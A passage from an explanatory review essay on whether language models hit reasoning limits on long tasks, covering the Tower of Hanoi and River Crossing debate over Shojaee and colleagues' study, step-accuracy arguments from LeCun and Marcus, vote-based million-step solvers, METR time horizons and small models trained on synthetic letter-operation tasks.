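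The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the collapse at eight disks too. Lawsen assumed that a model rewrites the full list of moves so far after every move, which would use up the token budget at about seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the assumption, along with a confusion between five and ten tokens per move, and the limit rose to 12 or 13 disks. In the corrected comment, Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before that limit.

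Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, make a similar calculation with eight tokens per move and also arrive at 13 disks. They say this matches the reported failures, but those failures begin at seven to nine disks.

Lawsen's revised argument is that models cut their answers short. A Twitter user had posted output in which a model stopped partway through a Hanoi solution, with a note that the pattern continued and the rest was omitted to avoid a long answer. Models clearly do this sometimes, but it cannot explain illegal moves that begin less than a fifth of the way through an eight-disk solution, because cutting a correct list short does not introduce illegal moves.

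The number of answers the models cut short is harder to determine. Shojaee and colleagues left out answers that did not follow the requested format, so the simulator may never have checked some abbreviated lists. R1's 18.2% success rate at eight disks is impossible with 25 attempts, but it would fit four successes out of 22.

Shorter answers and shorter thinking may have a common cause. The researchers measured effort by counting only the tokens in the chain of thought. According to Lawsen, models go straight to the final list of moves on tall towers, so a model could seem to make less effort while writing more in total. This doesn't explain the results on River Crossing or Checker Jumping, where the answers are short. On those puzzles, models may have learned in training to give up early on problems they rarely solve. An experiment that made them keep thinking past their usual stopping point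 could test this, but neither side ran one.

### River crossings without a solution

Lawsen also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across safely. The original paper included these puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. This was clearly a mistake, and the revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say they made the change because larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which alters the puzzles' structure.

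The correction has limited importance because most models already scored close to zero with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake at about the fourth move. In a chain of thought for two pairs, it treated a permitted position as a violation of the rules. Some of the failures therefore came from misapplying the rule about actors and agents rather than from the length of the solution.

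Lawsen claims that models scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible, but gives no examples. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solvable river-crossing puzzles without letting it run code. It failed every non-trivial case, including one with five pairs and a three-person boat, and in some cases insisted that the puzzle was impossible. If a model says this about solvable puzzles too, the same answer to an unsolvable one is weak evidence that it recognised the puzzle couldn't be solved.

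### Whether more moves make a puzzle harder

The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but very little thought per move. In the shortest solution, every second move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place, so someone who knows this routine never has to search. River Crossing does require search, because many combinations of people fit in the boat and most of them eventually break the puzzle's rule. Lawsen therefore argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

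The data support this when different puzzles are compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 31-move towers almost every time but failed on 11-move river crossings. Shojaee and colleagues report this contrast, but they don't think search fully explains it, since an 11-move crossing has far fewer possibilities than a 255-move tower. They suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. This is the coverage reading, although sceptics mostly cite the paper as evidence of a ceiling.

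The objection has less force when the comparison is between different sizes of the same puzzle. Solving eight disks takes the same routine as solving five, with more moves and more disks to keep track of. Shojaee and colleagues say this is why they focus on such comparisons.

Lawsen found another problem in the Blocks World prompt, which required the shortest sequence of moves although the simulator accepted any valid sequence. Finding a valid sequence is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of blocks grows. A model that took the instruction literally would have attempted the harder task. The revised paper's prompt no longer requires the shortest sequence, though the description of the puzzle still does.

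Shojaee and colleagues published their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. In that version, they added a comparison of another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with its ordinary counterpart, and an appendix responding to the main criticisms. They still say that reasoning models delay the collapse but run into the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones.

### Programs instead of lists

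Lawsen asked several models for a short program in Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote one with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and acknowledges that the number of trials was small.

The result is plausible, but it shows less than Lawsen claims. The program is a textbook exercise of a few lines, and thousands of copies must exist online. Writing it shows that a model knows the method for solving towers of any height. Shojaee and colleagues had put that method in the prompt, and the models still couldn't carry it out. Both experiments therefore point to a weakness in execution. The two sides disagree about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure by hand for hundreds of steps.

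Shojaee and colleagues think it is reasonable to ban models from using code on the puzzles. They compare a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing whether the student understands the method. Khan and colleagues reply that the ban reduces the model from solving the problem to writing out moves. The ban makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how reliably a model follows a procedure, but not for a company that only wants the puzzles solved.

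Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that a model that cannot reliably carry out a series of steps would struggle to write complex code or coordinate several tools. Khan and colleagues' results count against this. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the ordinary model GPT-4o solved crossings with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched through all possible trips. Without tools, o4-mini had failed at five pairs. Similarly, the models that failed to work out Koplow and colleagues' hidden formulas in writing could program a solution.

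Khan and colleagues then tried a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which made the puzzle too large for a simple exhaustive search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to a plan that worked.

This puzzle is easier than its size suggests. The boat holds four, so two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring it back, which means each pair always stays together. Repeating this moves all 20 pairs in 37 crossings. The step from five pairs to 20 therefore exaggerates how much the tools helped, and the comparison between the two models appears to rest on one long transcript from each. o4-mini's recovery from its own mistake is still informative, because the model did the kind of checking and correcting that Shojaee and colleagues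 had found to be limited in chains of thought.

### One move at a time

Perhaps the models failed because they had to remember where every disk was. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed that requirement. They connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, with thinking modes off, to a simulated Tower of Hanoi. The models made one move at a time, and the software reported the new position after each one. It also blocked illegal moves and showed the models the full history of the game.

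This help did not prevent the collapse. The models began to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They now failed because they kept returning to positions they had already visited. When they did this with eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

Su and colleagues also compared the models' moves with those of a perfect player and a player who moves at random. As the number of disks rose, the models' moves became less like both. If the models had got lost, their moves would have become more random, so the researchers concluded that they were following fixed patterns that suited small towers better than large ones. They suggest that a model finds it easier to write a complete solution because it can reproduce a sequence seen in training, whereas it must plan from the current position when it chooses one move at a time.

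This is reasonable evidence that losing track of the disks was not the only problem, at least for these two models. We can't infer from it how reasoning models would have done, because none were tested in the simulated environment. The researchers also ran each test only once and did not vary the temperature, and a low temperature can itself make a model more likely to repeat its choices.

Su and colleagues' other experiment bears more directly on Lawsen's objection. They asked ordinary and reasoning models for the whole solution in a single response, using puzzles with up to eight disks and allowing up to 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the token limit, yet accuracy still fell to near zero. Reasoning models again did better than ordinary ones before they failed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, likewise describes the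 original Hanoi failures as broken rules, repeated positions and invalid sequences rather than lists that ended too soon.

### Newer models on nine puzzles

The models in the original study are from an earlier generation. In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* compared five newer models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine puzzles. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked every answer. On average, success rates fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but the pattern varied widely between puzzles.

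| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models passed levels 1 and 2; only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4 |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable; the others often failed from level 2 |
| Checker Jumping | Several models failed at level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| Water Jug (measuring an exact amount with two jugs) | All passed level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5 |
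| Boolean satisfiability (making a set of logical conditions true) | Most failed from level 3; GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | All passed level 3; only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 passed even level 1 |

GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all its tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. River Crossing gives the most useful comparison, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the same tests and did much worse than both. The sharp failure that occurred at three pairs in 2025 now occurs at a larger number of pairs. This is evidence against a fixed limit on that puzzle, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size, data or training methods.

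The study concludes, more pessimistically, that models rely on brittle shortcuts and that progress on one kind of puzzle doesn't carry over to others. The second claim fits DeepSeek V3.2, which did very well on the Rubik's Cube but collapsed early on other puzzles. GPT-5 Pro is a poor fit, since the study itself describes that model's competence as nearly uniform across tasks.

Other features of the design make the collapses hard to interpret. The researchers define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest. Even a gradual decline has such a point, so finding a threshold doesn't show that accuracy fell sharply. They also label any answer a "collapse" if it was incomplete or their software couldn't read it, which mixes failures of reasoning with failures of format and length. The paper's worked example for the Water Jug puzzle stops one step short of the answer, with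 two and five units in the jugs when the target is four.

The study doesn't report the number of disks at each Tower of Hanoi level or the number of attempts. GPT-5 Pro failed at a level that two other models passed, but without the disk counts, we can't tell how many disks it takes for any of the three to fail. GPT-5 Pro may have made illegal moves, or it may have declined to write out a very long solution.

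The corrections and later tests show that only some of the original collapses were real. The failures with 13 or more disks and with six or more pairs were artefacts of the test. The models of early 2025 did fail at eight or nine disks when they had to write out every move, and Su and colleagues reproduced that result. Those models also failed at three pairs, but the best models in the 2026 study did not. In Blocks World, R1 solved no puzzles with 30 blocks. Gemini 3 Pro has since handled far larger puzzles, although Bohnet and colleagues arranged the blocks differently.

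### Gary Marcus's reading

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, took the study as support for an argument he had been making since the 1990s. In his June 2025 essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he argued that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data and break down outside it. A conventional program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for five disks also solves it for eight or twenty, because it applies the same rule each time. In Marcus's view, a model that fails at eight disks with the rule in its prompt isn't applying the rule. Shojaee and colleagues cite his book *The Algebraic Mind* when they call for more research on how models manipulate symbols.

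The mistakes on familiar moves are good evidence for part of Marcus's argument. A system that applied the recursion would make the same first moves with eight disks as with six, and make them equally well, but the models of 2025 did not. His argument also implies that larger models of the same kind will keep failing on problems just beyond their training data. The study could not test that because it covered only one generation of models.

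A common reply is that people fail too. Few people could write out the 255 moves needed for eight disks without a mistake, and nobody would conclude that they cannot reason. But the study did not compare the models with people, which Khan and colleagues list among its weaknesses, so the reply relies on a guess about how people would do. Marcus accepts that many people make mistakes on this puzzle, but he argues that we build computers to do reliably what people do badly. He adds that a machine that does worse than a simple program from the 1950s is a poor candidate for general intelligence.

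Another reply is that a model can write that simple program itself. Marcus can accept this with little change to his view, because he has long recommended combining neural networks with conventional symbolic software, and a model that runs code is such a combination. His view is then a claim about what the network can do by itself, and only a weak objection to the systems that companies now sell, most of which can run code.

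The Hanoi results show that the models of 2025 followed a known rule less accurately as the tower grew, but they don't show why, or whether further training would fix it. Systems that prompt a model for one move at a time and take a vote on each move have since completed more than a million moves without an error, though Marcus could fairly attribute part of that success to the ordinary program that counts the votes.

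## Long chains of easy steps

The Tower of Hanoi failures pointed to a weakness in execution, but the puzzle also requires a model to know a method. Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone, using a task with only easy steps and no planning.

The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so a mistake can only come from execution.

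The researchers ran this test on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the *pⁿ* formula, a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, which is clearly lower than the model's accuracy on the first turn.

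Within each family, larger models kept going for more turns. A test of single steps wouldn't show this gain from scale, because nearly all the models look equally good on the first turn. Greater knowledge can't explain the gain, since the prompt contains everything the model needs.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on. The growing text might have distracted them, or their own wrong answers might have misled them. To test these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. In some runs they made every earlier answer correct, and in others they inserted a chosen share of wrong ones. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

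Both explanations were partly right. When the record was correct, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, even for the largest models. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a series of wrong sums with more wrong sums.

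Training scale therefore fixed the trouble with long text but not the tendency to repeat errors. That tendency does not appear to be a fixed limit, however, because it disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the models work out each new turn more independently. Ordinary models also improved when they saw only the most recent turns, which supports the explanation based on deleted text. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, because the checks took up space and contained mistakes.

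It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory. The researchers searched annotated records of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such records is subjective.

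### How far models get in one answer

In another version of the task, the model receives many words at once and reports only the final sum. Sinha and colleagues found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, managed more than 100. The table's last column gives the error rate that would produce each result if errors were independent and their rate constant.

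| Reasoning model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 numbers | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 numbers | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 numbers | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 numbers | 1 in 540 steps |

GPT-5's implied step accuracy is 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's is 99.95%. This difference barely shows on short problems, but it lets GPT-5 handle a list five times as long. These results support the threshold reading well. The models can't have memorised the answers, because the researchers generate new lists by program, but they may still have practised addition, which is among the most familiar tasks.

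The limit on what models can do without a chain of thought has also risen. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several steps in a row, such as looking up one item to find the next. It solved so much of the test that its limit is hard to estimate, but the post's rough estimate is that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Its authors had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

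### LeCun's argument and its assumptions

LeCun used the *pⁿ* formula to argue that language models cannot be reliable. The formula assumes that a model errs equally often at every step and never recovers, so for any error rate above zero, the chance of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

The algebra is right, but it applies equally to a person copying out numbers, and its practical importance depends on how long the answers have to be. At GPT-5's implied error rate, success on the addition task would fall to 50% at about 6,800 steps. LeCun's conclusion also needs both assumptions to hold, and neither does. Models do worse than the formula predicts when errors lead to more errors, and better when they correct their own mistakes.

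Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, measured how often models solving mathematics problems started down a wrong path, noticed and still reached the right answer, using GPT-5 to identify these cases. Each of six models without reasoning training did this fewer than 50 times in 4,800 attempts, while each of four reasoning models did it more than 600 times. The researchers also cut off failed attempts partway through and inserted a doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" before letting the model continue. About 15% of these attempts then reached the right answer, although the inserted text gave no hint of what was wrong.

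The same study offers some evidence for a persistent kind of failure. GPT-5 sorted the wrong answers of models without reasoning training and labelled some as collapsed, meaning that the model repeated itself, drifted to another problem, became incoherent, got stuck in a loop or built on invented facts. The share of answers that were wrong fell from 52% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 29% for the one with 14 billion, but about 60% of the wrong answers were collapsed at both sizes. Across five models, the collapsed share of wrong answers stayed between 54.9% and 61.7%.

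Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models lose their surface mistakes faster than this kind of drift. Their counts don't support that for Qwen3, where collapsed answers fell by 45% and other errors by 41%, leaving collapse at about the same share of all errors. If collapse were a fixed limit, the number of collapsed answers would have stayed about the same and their share would have risen.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, make a stronger case for a ceiling than constant errors do. They treat the model's internal state as a point that drifts away from the correct path. Each step adds some noise, and each later step magnifies the drift that is already there. The longest chain that stays within a tolerated error Ψ is then roughly

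*N* = (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(*e*^(2λ) − 1)/σ²),

where σ² is the noise added per step and λ is the rate at which drift grows. Under the *pⁿ* formula, cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times longer. Here, once the noise is small, cutting it to a tenth only adds ln(10)/2λ steps, which is about 12 if drift grows by a tenth at each step (λ ≈ 0.1). If this described language models, better models would bring very little extra length.

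The claim that drift always grows is the weak point. A model that writes down "17" passes on exactly 17, however close it came to writing something else, so small deviations in its internal state need not carry over to the next step. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are also hard to reconcile with gains of a few steps at a time. Li and colleagues reported that scores fell with longer reasoning in models no newer than o1-mini. Their remedy is to have the model summarise its work and restart from the summary, which suggests that the limit applies to one unbroken chain.

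### Following links through a shuffled list

The steps in addition follow a set order. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested problems where the model has to find the next step itself. The prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, and the model must find a path from one point to another. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of links ahead a solver has to search to rule out every first step but one.

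On an older test of this kind, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%. But its problems had an average lookahead below two, so the researchers generated new ones with lookaheads from 2 to 800. On these, accuracy fell abruptly to zero, at a lookahead of around 100 to 200 for the reasoning models and at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches to choose from. The full o3 model, which the researchers could afford to test only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of problems with two branches and none with more. The reasoning models rarely reached their output limit, so cut-off answers do not explain the drop.

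The collapse also happened on chains without branches, where the solver only has to find the next link each time. Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as proof that the models cannot reason beyond a certain complexity. However, every model was almost perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of travel. The path was just as long, so its length alone did not cause the failures. A model can solve the ordered version by copying the list, but in the shuffled version it has to search the whole list at every step. That list grows with the path, so each step of a longer problem is harder, and the task's design violates the assumption that accuracy per step stays constant.

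R1's chains of thought support this explanation. The researchers read 20 cases in which R1 had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15, it had overlooked a link that was in the prompt, and in the other five it had missed one of the two branches at the start. Its later steps were usually consistent with that early mistake, so these were failures of lookup followed by sound reasoning.

Accuracy collapsed at smaller lookaheads when the researchers turned the links into sentences such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step of a proof. The drop began at lookaheads between 10 and 64, and accuracy ended up near random guessing. Most real problems are easier than that. In a large graph of facts from Wikidata, 99% of pairs of points have a lookahead of 100 or less. In a collection of mathematical proofs, though, a quarter are longer than about 32 lines.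 The number of lines in a proof only roughly corresponds to its lookahead, so this is a loose guide to where models would fail.

These models all date from early 2025 or earlier. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* tests somewhat newer ones on a similar problem. The model reads a shuffled list of equivalences and decides whether two variables are equal. With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2 got more than 90% of questions wrong at the worst setting. With its thinking mode on, it got about 1% wrong, as did GPT-5-mini. Since both DeepSeek results come from one model, the difference between them is due to inference compute and the training to use it.

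Without thinking, V3.2 was wrong about 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question about variables three links apart. The study describes these answers as near random, but they are far worse than guessing. The model seems to have answered "no" whenever the list did not state the equivalence directly, and no formula about random slips would predict such a consistent false rule.

DeepSeek-R1's error rates, 0.04% at three links and 0.78% at seven, don't fit the formula either. The study's explanation for the rise is that errors multiply along the chain, but if each link had the same chance of error, the rate at seven links would be only about 0.09%. Longer chains tend to occur in sparser networks, so other features of the problem changed along with the number of links.

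### A million moves by vote

If each step is reliable on its own and errors mostly come from the growing record, starting each step without that record should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return one move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed the new position to the next call.

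For each move, the program collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all agree with one another, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The table applies this to two moves. The model gets the first right 99.9% of the time, close to the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers, and the second, a hard move, 40% of the time.

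| Lead required | Easy move right | All 1,048,575 easy moves right | Hard move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 99.9% | Practically never | 40% |
| 2 votes | 99.9999% | 35% | 31% |
| 3 votes | 99.9999999% | 99.9% | 23% |

The system solved the puzzle without a single error. The vote lead it needs to accept an answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even much longer puzzles would need few extra votes per move. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate jumped to about 10% once an answer passed roughly 700 tokens. Without this filter, the model gave two wrong answers to the same move more often than it would have if its errors were independent. Even with the filter, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

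Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. When Shojaee and colleagues asked for the whole solution at once, models made mistakes earlier on taller towers, even on moves they could make correctly in shorter ones. The two studies used different models, but the comparison suggests that the tower's height itself was not the problem. Even a small model, when given the rule and the position, applies the rule about equally well at any height tested, which weakens Marcus's claim that such models don't apply the rule at all.

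Success of this kind shows much less about what a model can do alone. People chose the strategy, divided the task into single moves and decided what information to give each call. They could also estimate the error rate in advance because they already knew the correct move at every step. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight, and they describe finding good ways to split a task as an open problem. The result is therefore evidence against a limit on the length of tasks that a system built around a model can carry out. It leaves open whether a model could organise such a system for a task nobody has already solved.

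### Moves that voting gets wrong

The last column of the table shows the weakness of voting. If a model is wrong more than half the time on some move, and always in the same way, extra votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such moves in Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides. They put the solution strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time. The models almost never made a mistake on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few. One such move is enough to ruin the puzzle, because the next call receives only the wrong position, with no record that would reveal the mistake.

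In their remedy, the model first answers several times independently, and the program accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the program takes a vote over these longer predictions. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model may notice and correct. The table gives success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

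| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting on single moves | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 failed at 15 checkers but nearly always succeeded at 16. The result depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that this model reliably gets wrong. A limit on length or a build-up of random slips would not produce this pattern. Lookahead did not always help. At 14 checkers, a large Qwen3 model solved every puzzle by voting but only 84% with lookahead.

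The hard moves also differed between models. Pushkin and Abbé infer that the difficulty depends on the model, so different models voting together might correct each other's mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Sinha and colleagues had seen the same weakness in voting on the addition task, where a majority vote improved Gemma 3 only slightly, and much less than a chain of thought that used as many tokens.

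### Tasks measured in human time

Because most real work doesn't come as a list of equal steps, METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve of each model's success rate against that time to find the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, called its 50% and 80% horizons. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The last column, added here, gives the 80% horizon that Ord's assumption would predict from the 50% horizon.

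| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon in Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 232 minutes |

The measured 80% horizons are much shorter than a constant failure rate would predict. For Claude Opus 4.6, a constant rate would imply 93% success on 70-minute tasks, but the fitted curve gives 80%. The models seem to fail some tasks that are much shorter than those they can usually complete. Steps like the hard moves in Checker Jumping could produce the mixture of easy and hard tasks that Ord described, because a short task with one step that the model reliably gets wrong can be harder for it than a long task without such a step.

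The choice of threshold also changes how fast progress looks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months apart, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.4. The intervals overlap so widely that neither figure is reliable.

Estimates of time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for horizons, measured over models since 2023, dropped from 165 days to 131. Changes to the test therefore raised the estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

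The newest models are the hardest to measure. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 stretches to 60 hours, which suggests that such tasks are running short. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also has limited capacity, so it may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. According to Metavert, the page's last logged update was on 8 May 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

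Horizons that grow from minutes to hours are good evidence against a fixed limit on the length of software tasks that models can complete. They fit the threshold reading, but they would also grow if developers trained each new model on more tasks like METR's. METR can't rule this out from success rates alone, because it doesn't know everything the models were trained on.

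## Models whose training data are fully known

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training a model, usually a small one, only on data they have made up.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* uses this approach to test models on new tasks, lengths and formats. Here "mirage" refers to the reasoning itself, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues used the word for sudden jumps. The researchers, at Arizona State University, trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. When applying F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

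| Training | Test | Fully correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The same pairs of operations as in the test | Those pairs | 100% |
| Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| F1 twice | F1, then F2 | 0% |
| F1 twice | F2 twice | 0% |
| Strings of four letters | Strings of three or five letters | 0% |

Several of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning. A model cannot learn what the label F2 means if it never appears in the training data. A model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that other lengths exist, and one such model answered with four letters when given the five letters IGLLQ. When the researchers regrouped the training text to include a range of lengths, the model did better on new ones. Accuracy fell steadily as they inserted, deleted or replaced more symbols in the problems, but a problem may no longer have a definite answer once an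 unknown symbol has replaced a letter.

### A familiar step in an unfamiliar place

The test on the fourth pair is more informative because the model has been trained on both operations. If the training pairs are F1–F2, F2–F1 and F2–F2, the test asks for F1 twice, for example on APPL. The correct solution is NCCY and then APPL again, since two shifts of 13 letters return each letter to itself. The models always got the intermediate step right but almost never got the final answer right. According to the researchers, they copied the most similar solution from training, which here means applying F2 second and answering CCYN. The error was visible in the output of a model trained only on F1–F2. Asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP, it wrote UHFC, changed the second label to F2 and answered HFCU.

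Even the reported score of 0.01% is luck, because the wrong operation gives the right answer on a few strings, such as ANAN. This happens for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

Models could also reach the right answer through wrong steps. After training on F1–F2 alone, they answered every F2–F1 problem correctly, but none of their intermediate steps was right. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could apply them in the order they had practised, even though the problem specified the reverse. When the researchers added an operation whose order does matter, reversing the string, models got 0% of answers right on the same kind of test.

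The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is a sophisticated form of pattern matching, limited by the training data. Their models did behave that way, but little in the training data required anything more. In the three training pairs above, the second label is always F2 when the first is F1, so a model can ignore the second label in those cases and still solve every training problem. This false rule fits the data as well as the correct one does, as did the false rule for forming questions that some of Zhao and colleagues' models learned in the grammar experiment.

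A very small amount of extra data repaired the failure. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on data that included the missing operations, a 0.015% share was generally enough for the model to learn them quickly. If that is a share of all four-letter strings, it is about 69 examples. The researchers call such fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens what the model has covered. But 69 examples are far too few to memorise the answers for 456,976 strings, so the model probably reused operations it already had. Fine-tuning worked less well when the letters appeared in new orders. It helped when the examples closely resembled the test strings, but it made little difference once they differed by three edits.

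The study also offers a theorem. Let *B* be the largest possible loss, and let Δ measure how far the test problems lie from the training problems, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. With enough training examples, the average test loss is at most about

training loss + 2*B*Δ.

This guarantees good results close to the training data but doesn't predict bad results further away. With no overlap, the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss, so it is consistent with anything from perfect answers to complete failure.

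### From small models to large ones

The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models learned the practised problems faster but failed in the same way on new ones. This is good evidence that size alone does not lead a model to learn the correct rule when a false one fits the training data equally well.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the letter problems to test whether the result holds for ordinary language models. Both then scored 100% on practised pairs, but on the missing pair Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. The researchers take this as confirmation, but the fine-tuning was very heavy. Each model trained on about 3.1 million examples (24,000 batches of 128), more than six times the number of possible four-letter strings.

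After fine-tuning on problems with two operations, both models also scored 0% on problems with one. One operation is easier than two, so inability cannot explain this. The fine-tuning had evidently taught them to produce two steps whatever the question. The result shows that narrow training can make a capable model rigid. It doesn't show that the model was rigid beforehand. It also doesn't show that the model could not combine operations explained in words, because these prompts use only the bare labels F1 and F2.

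### Practice on chains of steps

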